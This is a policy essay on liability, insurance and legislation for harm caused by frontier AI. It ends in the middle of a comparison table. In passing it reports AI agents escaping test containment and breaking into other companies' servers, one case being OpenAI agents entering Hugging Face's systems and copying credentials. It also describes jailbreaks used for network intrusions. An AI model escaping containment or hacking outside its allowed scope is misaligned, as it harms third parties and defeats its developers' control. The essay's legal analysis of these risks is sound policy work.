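A government could require developers to insure themselves against harm they can't afford to pay for. In the trillion-dollar example, an insurer that covered all the harm would need at least $1 billion a year in premiums to cover its expected losses, or $500 million if the developer took the precaution. The developer would then spend $100 million on the precaution to get the lower premium.

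If the developer's own $50 billion remained at risk, it could break even on the precaution with $150 billion of insurance rather than the full $1 trillion. The precaution would save it $75 million in premiums and $25 million in its own expected losses.

This works only if the insurer can tell whether the developer has taken the precaution. If it can't, the premium stays the same and the developer again saves only $25 million. If the policy also protects the developer's own assets, the developer saves nothing and has less reason to be careful than without insurance. Economists call this moral hazard.

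In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) examines when insurers prevent more harm than moral hazard causes. An insurer can base a company's premium on its risk, make the company pay part of each loss, inspect it, or refuse coverage until it improves. Insurers have also funded safety research and lobbied for stricter regulation. But critics have documented insurers that underpriced risks to win customers, and some that encouraged policyholders to comply superficially or hide information.

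Trout argues that insurers reduce harm only under two conditions. First, there must be a problem for them to correct, such as companies that can't pay for the harm they cause, expect a government bailout or are too optimistic. He finds more room for improvement in catastrophic accidents that hurt outsiders than in ordinary product accidents, where a company already worries about losing customers. Second, insurers must be able and willing to reduce the risk. Whether they are depends on the kind of risk, policyholder and insurer, and on the structure of the insurance market.

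He finds many such problems in frontier AI, including a race for market share, overconfident founders, and a weak incentive to fund safety research, because the company that pays for it gets only part of the benefit. But he doubts that the market will solve them unaided. He prefers a narrow mandate for developers to insure against the catastrophic risks that ordinary policies exclude. Ideally, a single specialised mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders, would cover the few major developers. A developer could not satisfy the mandate with a "pure captive", an insurer that it owns itself.

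A mutual insurer, owned by the developers it covers, would not have to cut prices or relax its inspections to keep customers from going to a rival. Each developer would also have a reason to watch the others, because it would share their losses. But since the developers would own the insurer that inspects them, they might agree to go easy on one another. A start-up entering the market would also need cover from an insurer that its competitors owned.

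The insurer might not be able to pay either. An insurer that had promised $150 billion but had only $20 billion would save just $10 million a year in expected losses if the developer took the precaution, so it would have little reason to insist on the precaution. American nuclear power has a related problem. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) explains that the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps liability for a nuclear accident at the most insurance the industry can get. The cap is meant to get victims paid quickly, but it doesn't limit the damage an accident could do.

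An insurer would also have to set a price without any record of past AI catastrophes. If it put the yearly chance of disaster at 0.01% when it was 0.1%, it would charge a tenth of what it should, and the developer would save too little on its premium to justify taking the precaution. Trout discloses that he works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company and says it did not fund the research. His employer's interest is a reason to examine the proposal closely, though the narrow mandate he recommends would benefit insurers less than a broad one.

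### Punitive damages for near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in disasters too large for anyone to compensate, which he calls uninsurable risks. He proposes making developers pay for these risks before a catastrophe happens, by adding punitive damages, a payment on top of compensation, when they cause a smaller, related harm. He calls these smaller cases near misses, although they do cause some harm. According to *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, the aim is for those who create and deploy AI systems to expect to pay roughly as much as the harm they expect to cause.

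In the trillion-dollar example, the expected harm is $1 billion a year, of which the developer can expect to pay $50 million (0.1% of $50 billion). Punitive damages would have to cover the other $950 million. If there is a 20% chance of a near miss each year, the award for each one would be

$950 million / 0.2 = $4.75 billion.

Suppose the $100 million precaution halves the chance of a near miss as well as the chance of a catastrophe. The developer then saves $475 million a year in expected punitive damages and $25 million in expected compensation for a catastrophe. That comes to $500 million, the same as society's saving, so the developer takes the precaution.

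If near misses were rarer, the awards would have to be larger. At a 1% chance a year, each would have to be $95 billion, almost twice what the developer owns, so it again couldn't pay. A risk that gives no warning would never lead to an award. Weil acknowledges this limit in a post for the Institute for Law & AI. He adds that one laboratory's progress may push others to hurry and take less care, and that liability can't sensibly make the first laboratory pay for the harm the others cause as a result.

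A developer might also prevent near misses without making a catastrophe less likely. In the example, that could save it $475 million a year and leave the trillion-dollar risk unchanged. Removing the impossible tasks from OpenAI's tests might have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, but it would do little about a model that tried to escape for another reason. Better monitoring could help in both cases.

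Weil accepts that this danger is real. He would allow punitive damages only to the extent that the most cost-effective ways to prevent the smaller harm would also reduce the uninsurable risk. The size of the award would depend heavily on how closely the two risks are correlated.

A court would then have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened, and how much a particular precaution would have changed that chance. Having to do this would remove one of liability's main advantages. *Corrective Taxation versus Liability* (Shavell, 2011) points out that the state normally doesn't have to work out the expected harm, because injurers pay for the harm that occurs. If a court can estimate catastrophic risk well enough to set a $4.75 billion award, a regulator could probably estimate it well enough to require the $100 million precaution before anyone was hurt.

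One advantage of Weil's proposal over such a rule is that the developer could look for a cheaper precaution that the regulator hadn't thought of. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) rejects the view that liability should mainly fill gaps until proper regulation arrives. Besides punitive damages, Weil's framework includes strict liability and requirements to carry more insurance as a model's potentially dangerous capabilities grow, according to an announcement of a talk he gave in February 2026 (Harvard College, 2026).

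## Who should pay when a frontier model causes harm

The threat of a lawsuit makes developers careful only if an injured person could win one. Whether they could win depends on who caused the harm. A criminal may have misused a model that the developer sold to the public, or the developer's own AI agents may have broken into another company during a test. Most opponents of liability are thinking of criminal misuse, and much of their argument doesn't apply to harm caused by the developer's own agents.

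### A lawsuit over a cyberattack

Suppose a developer's testers find a jailbreak that gets its new model to plan network intrusions, and the developer releases the model without fixing the problem. A criminal uses the same jailbreak to break into a hospital and lock its computers. A patient dies because the staff can't see her records, and her family sues the developer.

In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 article in the Yale Journal on Regulation, Ramakrishnan writes that negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing American law. To win, a plaintiff would have to show that the developer owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused a foreseeable harm.

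Duty is the easiest element to establish. Everyone must take reasonable care not to injure other people or damage their property. The duty covers purely financial loss and emotional distress only in narrow circumstances, so the family has a clearer claim than a nearby clinic that lost income because the hospital stopped referring patients.

Breach means the developer failed to take reasonable care. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that courts look at expert opinion and precedent, and treat a failure to follow industry safety standards as strong evidence of negligence. Leaving a known jailbreak open would probably count against the developer. The developer could answer that the only available fix would have blocked a great many harmless requests, and a jury would have to decide whether that reason was good enough.

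Causation is harder. Suppose the criminal had an 80% chance of success with the model and would have had a 30% chance without it. Given that he succeeded, the probability that the model made the difference is

(0.8 − 0.3) / 0.8 = 62.5%.

The usual standard is "more likely than not", so a 62.5% probability would be enough to show that the model caused the death. But the family must also show that the developer's carelessness caused it. If the missing fix would have stopped the jailbreak only three times in four, the probability falls to about 47% (0.75 × 62.5%), and the family loses. The family would also lose if an open-weight model would have given the criminal a 50% chance of success, because the probability that the developer's model caused the death would then be 37.5%.

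In practice, Ramakrishnan points out, judges often require less proof of causation when the evidence of carelessness is strong. In one well-known ruling, Guido Calabresi, by then a federal judge, held that a jury could find that a negligent act caused an accident if the act was negligent because it made that kind of accident more likely. Under that approach, the family could probably get their case to a jury.

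Foreseeability matters because the harm to the patient came through a criminal's misuse of the developer's model. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, courts now tend to excuse a defendant for somebody else's misuse only if it was unforeseeable. Developers have publicly warned about cyberattacks for years, and this developer had already found the jailbreak the criminal used. But foreseeability is a flexible concept, and some courts have used it, or other doctrines, to protect manufacturers from claims judges thought undesirable, so different states could decide the same case differently.

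### The argument that only the user should pay

The case against making developers pay for misuse has four premises:

1. A general-purpose model has so many uses that its developer cannot foresee or prevent the harmful ones.
2. The user chooses to do the harm, so the user is responsible for it.
3. Lawsuits over misuse would let courts set the standards for a general-purpose technology, without anyone voting on them.
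4. Only large companies could bear the risk of being sued.

The conclusion is that the law should go after the people who misuse models and leave developers alone.

Howard (2024), the head of a small AI laboratory, states the first premise most plainly in *SB-1047 will stifle open-source AI and decrease safety*, a submission on California's bill. He compares a model to a word processor, a calculator and a web browser, whose makers cannot ensure that nobody uses them for harm. *Blenders Versus Bombs*, which also criticizes the bill, calls it practically impossible for a developer to rule out harmful uses.

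Both are right that a developer can't guarantee this, but negligence law requires only reasonable care against foreseeable harm, and the developer in the hospital case had foreseen the attack in some detail. Ramakrishnan still accepts much of the premise. He imagines one model that teaches a novice enough programming to rob a crypto wallet, and another that helps a criminal send malicious emails faster. He thinks it implausible that either developer should pay merely because its model was useful to a criminal. The breadth of a model's uses is therefore a good reason not to make developers pay for all misuse, but it doesn't excuse carelessness about the misuse they already test for.

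The comparison with older tools is also of limited help. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil contrasts models with guns: nobody can make a gun that works for home defence but not for murder, while AI developers are building safeguards meant to separate good uses from bad. Weil is too optimistic about these safeguards, since a model often cannot distinguish an honest request from the same request made by a criminal. But a developer that hosts its model can monitor accounts, close them and fix a jailbreak after release, which the maker of a calculator cannot do.

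The second premise appeals to a strong moral intuition. The criminal is certainly more to blame than the developer, and in principle the family could sue him too. But the law often holds a second party responsible for making a crime easy. In 2008 Florida's highest court recognised that someone who keeps anthrax has a duty to guard against a thief stealing it and using it to kill. However, courts have ruled that car dealers need not check whether their customers have driving licences, and Congress has shielded gun makers from most suits over crimes committed with their guns.

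The difference between these cases is mostly a judgement about policy. Courts don't want to burden an ordinary activity like selling cars, but anthrax is so dangerous that the burden seems worth it. Providing a language model for most uses resembles selling cars. A model that can run a network intrusion by itself is closer to the anthrax, at least when the developer has knowingly left its safeguards poor.

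Dean Ball, who has written with Ramakrishnan on regulating frontier companies, worries about the third premise. *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, from his newsletter Hyperdimensional, recounts how American judges, juries and scholars built strict product liability largely without a legislative vote, and warns that judges could extend it to AI in the same way. Ball also complains that damages resemble a casino, in which a few lucky claimants win huge sums. One verdict on a general-purpose model could have wide effects. A jury that heard only about the hospital would decide whether the developer should have blocked the request, and the developer might then block similar requests from thousands of security engineers the jury never heard from.

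There is some evidence that this can happen. Ramakrishnan notes that exposure to lawsuits probably drove some vaccine makers from the market, and that vaccine research flourished after Congress shielded them. He argues that negligence law already has ways to limit the damage. A judge can rule that developers owe no duty in a whole category of cases, or dismiss a weak claim before it reaches a jury, and he thinks judges may need to do so often in misuse cases. Judges would still be setting the standards, though a legislature that dislikes the results can change them by statute if its members can agree on one.

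Courts also have advantages that Ball's account leaves out. Van der Merwe and colleagues argue that many courts in many states are harder for an industry to capture than one agency, and that a court can decide what care was required after seeing what went wrong. They concede that the process is slow. A case can take years, and most settle without setting a precedent. For the next few years, the greater danger may therefore be that courts write hardly any rules for AI, rather than that they write bad ones.

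Software companies mostly disclaim responsibility in their terms of service, and Ball doubts that this protection should last much longer for AI. He would like AI agents to negotiate contracts that divide the risk between a developer and its customers, with provisions for compensating bystanders. A reader's comment beneath the essay points out that the main dispute is about a careless developer and an injured stranger who have no contract with each other.

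Howard's other main point is the fourth premise, that if makers of general tools are liable for misuse, only big businesses with well-funded legal teams will be able to make them. Being sued is expensive even for a defendant who wins. A $5 million defence would hardly trouble OpenAI, but it could close a laboratory with 20 employees.

A statute can address Howard's worry with a threshold, but the common law of negligence has none, so his worry applies more strongly to negligence than to the bill he was criticising. In practice the causation requirement gives small developers some protection, because a criminal who used a weak model could usually have done as well with another.

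Howard warns that regulation could burden open-weight developers disproportionately, because they often lack a large company's resources for dealing with it. But Ramakrishnan observes that they may also be the hardest developers to sue. If a criminal uses a hosted model, the developer's logs can link it to the attack, but if he downloads the weights and runs them at home, the victim may never learn which model he used. The requirement to prove causation therefore favors the riskier kind of release. Negligence law partly offsets this, because a developer that published dangerous weights without a good reason would look careless if the victim did trace the attack.

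Together, the premises justify narrow liability for misuse, but not immunity. They also don't establish that rules for users would be enough, and not all opponents of liability believe they would be. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, expects even well-designed use-based rules to fall short, and would protect developers from misuse claims only if they accept private oversight.

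### Strict liability and negligence

Weil thinks the negligence standard is too lenient. If a developer does all the standard testing and somebody then jailbreaks the model to run an enormous scam, the developer will probably pay nothing, even if its engineers knew that the safeguards were unlikely to hold. He says this because he expects courts to examine a developer's precautions but not its decision to build or release the model. Similarly, when a driver runs someone over, the court considers whether he was speeding or drunk, but not whether he needed such a large car or whether the trip was worth the risk.

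Weil would treat frontier development as an "abnormally dangerous" activity, like blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger, so developers would pay for the resulting harm however careful they were. He argues that best practices are a poor standard in a field where nobody knows how to make the product safe, and that developers are better placed than regulators to balance safety against innovation. He expects them to do so if they have to pay for any harm they cause.

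Ramakrishnan objects mainly that strict liability would make developers pay for all the harm their models cause, though they receive only some of the benefits. Suppose a model answers questions about safe doses of a common medicine. The answers are worth $100 million a year to users, and the developer earns $10 million of that. The answers also contribute to $20 million of harm a year, so society's net gain is $80 million. Under strict liability the developer loses $10 million a year, so it trains the model to refuse. Under negligence it can keep answering if the court agrees that the benefits justify the risk.

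Weil replies that if AI is worth having, customers will pay higher prices and development will continue at roughly the same pace. That works if the developer can charge at least $20 million for the answers, but not if most of the value goes to people who pay a flat subscription or nothing. In another article, Weil suggests subsidies for socially useful AI. Ramakrishnan answers that a general subsidy wouldn't help, since the developer could take the money and still refuse the medical questions. The government would have to subsidise those answers specifically, and it would need to know a great deal about them to set the right amount.

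If the harm were $200 million instead, the model should refuse, and Weil's complaint about negligence would matter. A court that asked only whether the developer had added the usual warnings might miss that the developer shouldn't have offered the answers at all. Ramakrishnan denies that courts are limited to asking about warnings. Pennsylvania's highest court has held that a drug company breaches its duty by selling a drug that it should know is too harmful for anyone. Ramakrishnan also looked for a case in which an AI developer argued in its defence that its model's behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent, and found none. The developers all claimed to have taken reasonable precautions.

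That is decent evidence of what defendants think juries will accept, but the cases he cites mostly concern chatbots that allegedly encouraged suicide, which a jury may find easy to condemn. Whether a company should have released a frontier model at all, given the model's benefits to medicine and software, is a much larger question, and judges might well keep it from the jury.

A narrower proposal would apply strict liability only to abnormally dangerous capabilities, such as designing new pathogens. Ramakrishnan gives three reasons for doubt:

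- Courts have generally applied this doctrine to people who use dangerous things and not to those who sell them.
- An activity counts as abnormally dangerous partly because it is uncommon, and dangerous capabilities are spreading.
- It is hard to say where the category ends. If running a whole cyberattack is inside it, a court must still place the ability to find flaws in complicated code, and then in simple code.

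A legislature could overrule the first two. The third is a serious problem for hacking, where defenders need the same skills as attackers, but it is less serious for pathogens, because far fewer people have a legitimate reason to design them.

Ramakrishnan also argues that a negligence rule gives better incentives to a developer facing a disaster it could not fully pay for. In his example, a developer has $5 billion in assets and a possible disaster would cost $200 billion. Without a safety programme, the chance of disaster is 2%. The figures below, in millions of dollars, add the cost of each programme to the developer's expected losses in court.

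| Safety programme | Cost | Chance of disaster | Total under strict liability | Total under negligence, if a court finds the programme adequate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 10 | 1% | 60 | 10 |
| Advanced | 50 | 0.5% | 75 | 50 |
| Comprehensive | 200 | 0.1% | 205 | 200 |

Under strict liability, the developer chooses the basic programme because it loses at most $5 billion in any disaster. Under negligence, it chooses the advanced programme if a court would accept nothing less, because it would then spend $50 million and owe nothing, rather than the $60 million it would expect to pay with the basic one.

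Ramakrishnan says that negligence would also encourage the comprehensive programme, but on his own numbers the incentive is too weak. If the court required that programme, the developer would still prefer to spend $10 million and risk bankruptcy. Society would gain from the programme, because the extra $150 million would cut the expected harm from $1 billion to $200 million. Negligence is better than strict liability here, but neither rule gets the developer to adopt the comprehensive programme.

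In 2024 he argued in the Wall Street Journal that tort law was the best way to regulate AI, partly because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet emerged. He now writes that they are emerging and that lawsuits cannot be the main defence against them.

### What SB 1047 would have changed

California's SB 1047 was the most prominent attempt to write developer liability into a statute. Ball calls it a tort liability bill, though not a strict liability one, and says it came "within an inch" of becoming law.

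SB 1047 would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train, according to Safe Secure AI's *Open Letter Supporting SB1047 from Academics*. Their developers would have had to take reasonable care against "critical harms", such as mass casualties or a cyberattack causing at least $500 million in damage. The attorney general would have enforced the law but, after amendments in August 2024, could have sought civil penalties only if a violation had caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety.

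Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, had considered going further. In a May 2024 letter on a website supporting the bill, Safe Secure AI (2024), he wrote that he had rejected automatic liability for damage, a licence requirement, and a right for any member of the public to sue.

The bill would therefore have given the family in the hospital example no new claim. One death and a few million dollars of damage would also have fallen far below the bill's threshold for a critical harm. The bill might have helped such families indirectly, since courts often treat the breach of a safety statute as strong evidence of negligence. But it would mostly have added a public enforcer for disasters and left ordinary lawsuits unchanged.

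Many of the attacks on SB 1047 described a much stricter requirement than a duty of reasonable care. R Street's *Coalition Letter on California Bill SB 1047* objected that developers would have to guarantee, before training began, that nobody could misuse their models. That objection concerned an early version of the bill, which let developers avoid some duties by certifying that their models were safe. Developers could still fairly complain that nobody yet knew what reasonable care required.

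Anthropic pressed for liability instead of rules enforced before any harm occurs. Weil described a letter in which the company asked California to hold developers responsible for an actual catastrophe if their safety plans fell short of best practices and this contributed to it. He welcomed the emphasis on deterrence but thought the standard too weak, because a company could follow the best practices of a young field and still release something dangerous. He also pointed out that a developer would not have to pay damages if its model had destroyed the legal system.

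Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security because smaller specialised models could be just as dangerous. He also objected that it applied strict standards even to a large model's basic functions, regardless of whether the system was used in a high-risk setting. This second objection is close to Howard's request that California regulate uses. Neither objection concerns who should pay after a disaster, so the veto is weak evidence that liability itself was unacceptable.

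### When the developer's own system does the harm

Most of the case against liability, which rests on four premises, doesn't apply when a developer's agents attack somebody during a test. No customer has chosen to commit a crime, and the developer picked the task, so it doesn't have to foresee what millions of strangers might do. Courts would be judging how one company ran one test, so other people would learn little from the ruling about how they may use the model. Only the concern about small companies still applies, and few of them run hundreds of hacking agents at once.

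Ball's proposed protection covers misuse by customers, so under it a certified developer would still be liable for what its own systems did. Ramakrishnan and Weil both want developers to pay in such cases, but they disagree about whether the victim should have to prove carelessness.

In May 2024, Van der Merwe and colleagues described a hypothetical case in which researchers ask a model to write a computer worm as part of a test, and the worm escapes through a weakness in the company's containment. They thought the developer could plausibly be liable for negligence. Two years later, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and got into Hugging Face's servers.

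That incident fits negligence well. OpenAI restarted its tests after fixing only part of the problem, and it lacked monitoring that it later thought would have raised the alarm in time. The agents' logs also make causation much easier to prove than in the hospital case. Anthropic could offer a better defence, because its break-ins were very rare and followed a misunderstanding with a contractor about internet access. A jury might still decide that a careful company would have checked the connection itself.

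However, these incidents expose a gap in negligence law. The agents copied data and credentials, and the victims' main losses were probably the cost of investigating and securing their systems. If a court treated those costs as purely financial, the developer might have owed no duty to prevent them. Ramakrishnan calls this a "remedial black hole". He would let courts close the gap by borrowing from criminal and intentional tort law. Developers would have a duty to take care that their models don't do anything that would be a crime or an intentional tort if a person did it. For hacking, courts could use the federal computer-crime statute to define that duty.

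He would also make carelessness easier to prove. Under his "behavioral malfunction" rule, a victim who showed that a model had behaved in a clearly flawed way could take the case to a jury without further evidence of what the developer did wrong. One test of a malfunction is whether the behaviour would be seriously unlawful in a human, as breaking into a company's servers would be. This test draws on work by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues on AI that follows the law. The developer could still try to persuade the jury that it had been careful.

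This rule would help victims like Anthropic's, who would otherwise need an expert to explain how a frontier laboratory should run its tests. Ramakrishnan notes that many such experts used to work at the laboratories, may still own shares in them, or depend on them for access to models.

Strict liability is easier to defend for harm from a developer's own tests than for misuse. Weil compares developers to companies that blast with dynamite. The comparison is poor for misuse, because a developer that sells access is more like the shop that sold the dynamite. It fits tests better because the developer itself runs the hacking agents with their safeguards off. Hardly anyone else does this, and the companies it could harm don't directly benefit from it.

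But courts also ask whether reasonable care would remove most of the danger, and in 2026 it apparently would have. Reasonable care meant checking whether the test network could reach the internet and watching what the agents did. When ordinary care would have prevented the harm, a negligence rule already makes the developer pay, and strict liability adds little except a simpler trial. Strict liability would also make every difficult test a financial risk, including tests the public wants developers to run.

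Negligence and strict liability would lead to different results if a developer isolated a test properly and the agent still escaped through a flaw that nobody knew about. This is plausible, because GPT-6 Astra has already found new flaws in widely used software. The developer would not have been negligent, so the victim would bear the loss unless the law imposed strict liability. Making the developer pay seems fairer, since the developer chose to run the agent and the victim had no say. It would also give developers a reason to consider whether the most dangerous tests are worth running. A legislature could limit strict liability to escapes of this kind and keep negligence as the rule for misuse.

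Products liability, which many scholars favour for AI, would not cover every harm from a frontier model, because it applies only to products that somebody has sold or distributed. A court in Florida has treated a chatbot as a product, but the doctrine excludes models that never leave the company and weights that are stolen. It usually also excludes weights that a developer lends to a trusted tester.

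### Bills that would let victims sue

State legislatures have so far concentrated on chatbots. California has given people a right to sue over certain injuries from companion chatbots, and Michigan and Florida have considered similar bills for children. These measures follow lawsuits by the families of people who died after long conversations with a model. Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle five of the lawsuits.

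California's AB 316, passed in 2025, bars defendants from avoiding civil liability by arguing that the AI acted autonomously. If a developer's agents escaped a test and broke into another system, the developer could still argue that it had been careful, but not that the agents had acted on their own.

The AI LEAD Act (S. 2937), a 2025 Senate bill, would create a federal right to sue AI developers, based on products liability. Injured people would then not have to argue in each state about whether software is a product. The bill fits the chatbot cases well, but if courts read it in line with ordinary products liability, it would offer much less help to a company that another developer's test agents had attacked.

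Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, would give developers a duty to "prevent and mitigate foreseeable harm to users". The law firm Jones Walker wrote in January 2026 that the Federal Trade Commission would enforce the duty by making rules. The duty concerns harm to users, and the user in the hospital attack was the criminal. It would not obviously benefit the patient's family or Hugging Face.

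Both proposals therefore do more for a developer's customers than for strangers, who, unlike customers, can't choose another product. Neither is law, and both face the same January deadline as the FRONTIER Act.

Ramakrishnan suggests different statutes, because negligence and strict liability both give a developer a reason not to look too closely for harm it may have caused. Whatever it finds can become evidence against it. He proposes damages beyond compensation for a developer that loses a lawsuit and had not taken reasonable steps to discover and disclose the incident. A similar penalty would apply to a developer that had not hired competent outsiders to look for risks of that kind. After a catastrophe, its directors could be personally liable for not hiring such outsiders, or for leaving out a precaution that a comparable developer was already using.

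Personal liability would give directors something to lose even if their company went bankrupt, though they couldn't pay for a catastrophe either. The penalty for concealment is more promising, because a developer that expected to be found out would lose less by disclosing the harm than by hiding it. But if nobody traced the harm to the developer, there would be no lawsuit and so no penalty. Ramakrishnan accepts that changes like these probably can't overcome the incentive to stay ignorant, so he also wants independent inspectors.

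## Disclosure in exchange for protection from lawsuits

Ramakrishnan would make developers pay more for harm they conceal. A legislature could instead reward disclosure by protecting developers from some lawsuits if they publish their safety plans. Supporters can argue that a published plan lets regulators and customers act before an accident, while a lawsuit comes years later, when a court may use hindsight to punish a company that was careful. Whether the public gains depends on how much developers must disclose and which victims lose their claims.

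### What SB 3444 offers developers

Senator Bill Cunningham introduced the clearest example in Illinois in February 2026. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), or SB 3444, covers any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations or more than $100 million of computing. After a disaster, a court would have to answer four questions:

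1. Did the harm reach 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage?
2. Did the model cause or materially enable the harm in one of two ways? Either somebody made or used a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or the model itself did something, without meaningful human intervention, that would be a crime if a person did it.
3. Did the developer cause the harm intentionally or recklessly?
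4. Did the developer publish a safety protocol, follow it before releasing the model, and publish a transparency report at release?

If the answers are yes, yes, no and yes, the developer owes nothing.

Because of the size threshold, a developer's liability can fall as the harm grows. Suppose courts award $10 million for each death. A developer whose carelessness helps a terrorist kill 99 people would owe $990 million, but if one more person died it would owe nothing. The largest developers could pay a billion dollars, so the bill would remove liability in cases where the threat of being sued could still make them more careful.

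Oddly, the second question also means that victims can still sue the developer if a hacker directs an attack, because a human intervened, but not if the model plans and carries out the attack alone. Yet the more autonomous a model is, the more its developer can do to prevent harm compared with anyone else.

To qualify for this protection, a developer must summarise how it tests for critical harms, sets danger thresholds, chooses safeguards, secures unreleased weights, monitors deployed models and decides when a model needs new tests. It must also state whether it uses outside evaluators, but it does not have to use them. The transparency report names the model and summarises the test results and the developer's response to any risks. The developer may redact both documents to protect security or trade secrets.

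The bill does not require the plan to be good. Read literally, it also requires the developer to follow the plan only until release. A developer that promised to monitor its users and later stopped could argue that it was still protected.

Many developers could get the protection without disclosing anything new. A developer complies with SB 3444 if it complies with another state's substantially similar framework, and California's SB 53 already requires large developers to publish a framework of their own. A developer with a similar protocol could also qualify by agreeing to the EU's code of practice or by letting a federal agency evaluate its models. No developer needs a new protocol or report for a model if it doesn't reasonably foresee a material difference from one it has already evaluated. Illinois would therefore give up its residents' claims largely in return for documents that the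 biggest companies already publish for other governments.

### OpenAI's support and Anthropic's opposition

OpenAI backed SB 3444 in April. *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits* (Tolomia, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who said that this approach would reduce serious risks while getting the technology to people and businesses in Illinois. Caitlin Niedermeyer, who testified for OpenAI, argued against a "patchwork of inconsistent state requirements" and for a federal framework. The bill partly fits that aim, since it would lapse once the federal government adopted overlapping requirements. But a preference for uniform rules isn't a reason to protect developers from lawsuits, because Congress could make liability uniform too.

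Anthropic opposed the bill. Cesar Fernandez, who runs its relations with state and local governments, called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability", according to *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026). "All" is an exaggeration, since victims could still sue over smaller harms and reckless conduct. Anthropic supported a rival bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3261* (2026), which would require frontier developers and large chatbot providers to publish and follow a public safety and child protection plan. According to Munis, it would also make developers liable if a model caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress.

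Two law professors told Munis that SB 3444 requires too little of developers. Anat Lior of Drexel University said that a company's state of mind typically doesn't matter legally when its activities are highly dangerous, and that victims would find it very hard to prove intent. She was comparing the bill with strict liability, which courts may never apply to AI developers, but the bill is lenient even compared with negligence. To prove recklessness, victims would usually have to show that the developer knew about a serious risk and ignored it. Gabriel Weil called the bill's approach "pretty indefensible", because developers would get nearly complete protection in extreme events for meeting a very weak requirement.

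The bill was still in committee in July, according to BillTrack50 (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) lists three extensions of the committee deadline but no vote, and the Senate sent the bill back to its Assignments Committee on 22 May.

Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Illinois audit law. *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* (Zimmermann, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed it. Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* had already suggested, citing developments in Illinois, that OpenAI was adapting to a changing political mood. According to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, SB 315 does not let injured people sue under it, so they would have to rely on ordinary tort law.

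### Ball's certification scheme and draft statute

Developers would take on more obligations under Dean Ball's framework for private governance. A government commission would license private organisations to write safety standards. A developer could choose to seek certification from one of these organisations, which would then audit the developer every year. Certification would protect the developer from tort claims over customers' misuse of its models, unless the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent (extremely careless). Victims could still sue over harm from the developer's own use of its models, including harm from a model that escaped from a test. Ball compares developers to telephone companies, which fraud victims can't sue just because a swindler used the phone.

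The main improvement on SB 3444 is that somebody other than the developer decides which precautions are adequate. But the private organisations would compete for clients, so developers might choose the most lenient. The government could revoke a lenient organisation's licence, which would end the protection of every developer it had certified. This gives developers a reason to avoid careless certifiers, but it could also make the government hesitate to revoke a licence. If one organisation had certified three of the five leading developers, losing its licence would expose all three to lawsuits, including any that had been careful.

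Ball also suggests that the protection could weaken or disappear above a certain level of harm, such as $500 million in property damage. SB 3444, by contrast, protects developers only above its threshold.

A separate proposal, the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025), is a draft federal transparency statute with no protection from lawsuits. Any developer that had spent at least $1 billion on AI research and development over three years would have to publish a safety framework, including criteria for stopping training or deployment. If minors might foreseeably use its models, a developer with at least 25 million monthly users would also have to publish a specification of how those models should behave. A developer could redact sensitive details but would have to justify the redactions and keep the full text for five years. The Federal Trade Commission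 would enforce these duties.

The draft endorses tort law as better suited to a fast-changing technology than static regulations or licences. Courts would consider how the developer had distributed the model and whether anyone had material control over it when the harm occurred, but neither fact would create a presumption for or against liability. These factors might help an open-weight developer argue that it could no longer control what people did with its model.

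In return for disclosure, the draft would bar states for three years from adopting new rules on how developers build, test and release models in four areas: pricing, discrimination, mental health and disclosure itself. This would address much of OpenAI's complaint about a patchwork of state rules, but it would not protect developers from lawsuits by injured people.

### California's SB 813

On 9 September 2026 Governor Newsom signed a law that resembles part of Ball's certification scheme. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives California's Government Operations Agency until January 2028 to set criteria for "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. These auditors can't accept fees that depend on their findings. According to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026), a version from January would have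 created a new state commission, but the final law does not.

The final law doesn't protect anyone from lawsuits or require developers to hire an auditor. If somebody sues over harm from an AI system, an audit of the system against a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A jury could treat the audit as a sign of care and still decide that the developer should have noticed an obvious danger. Failing to meet one of the standards doesn't by itself make a developer liable. The law therefore gives developers a modest reason to pay for an audit, because it might help them in court.

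### An honest plan that is plainly inadequate

The differences between these rules are clearest when a developer follows its published plan but the plan is weak. Suppose the plan's only test of whether a model will help with biological weapons is a set of 50 questions, which one employee asks each new model in an afternoon. The plan covers every other topic SB 3444 requires. The developer follows it, accurately reports that the model refused all 50 questions, and releases the model. A terrorist rewords one question, gets the help he needs and kills 150 people. Assume the victims' families can prove that better testing would have prevented the attack.

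The table shows who would bear the loss. It compares this with a case in which the developer's own agents, running on a released model, do $2 billion of damage by hacking without human direction.

| Rule | Terrorist misuses the model | Developer's own agents do the damage |
|---|---|---|
| SB 3444 | The families, unless the developer was reckless | The victims, unless the developer was reckless |
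| Ball's certification | The families, if the developer is certified and was not reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent | The developer, if it was careless |
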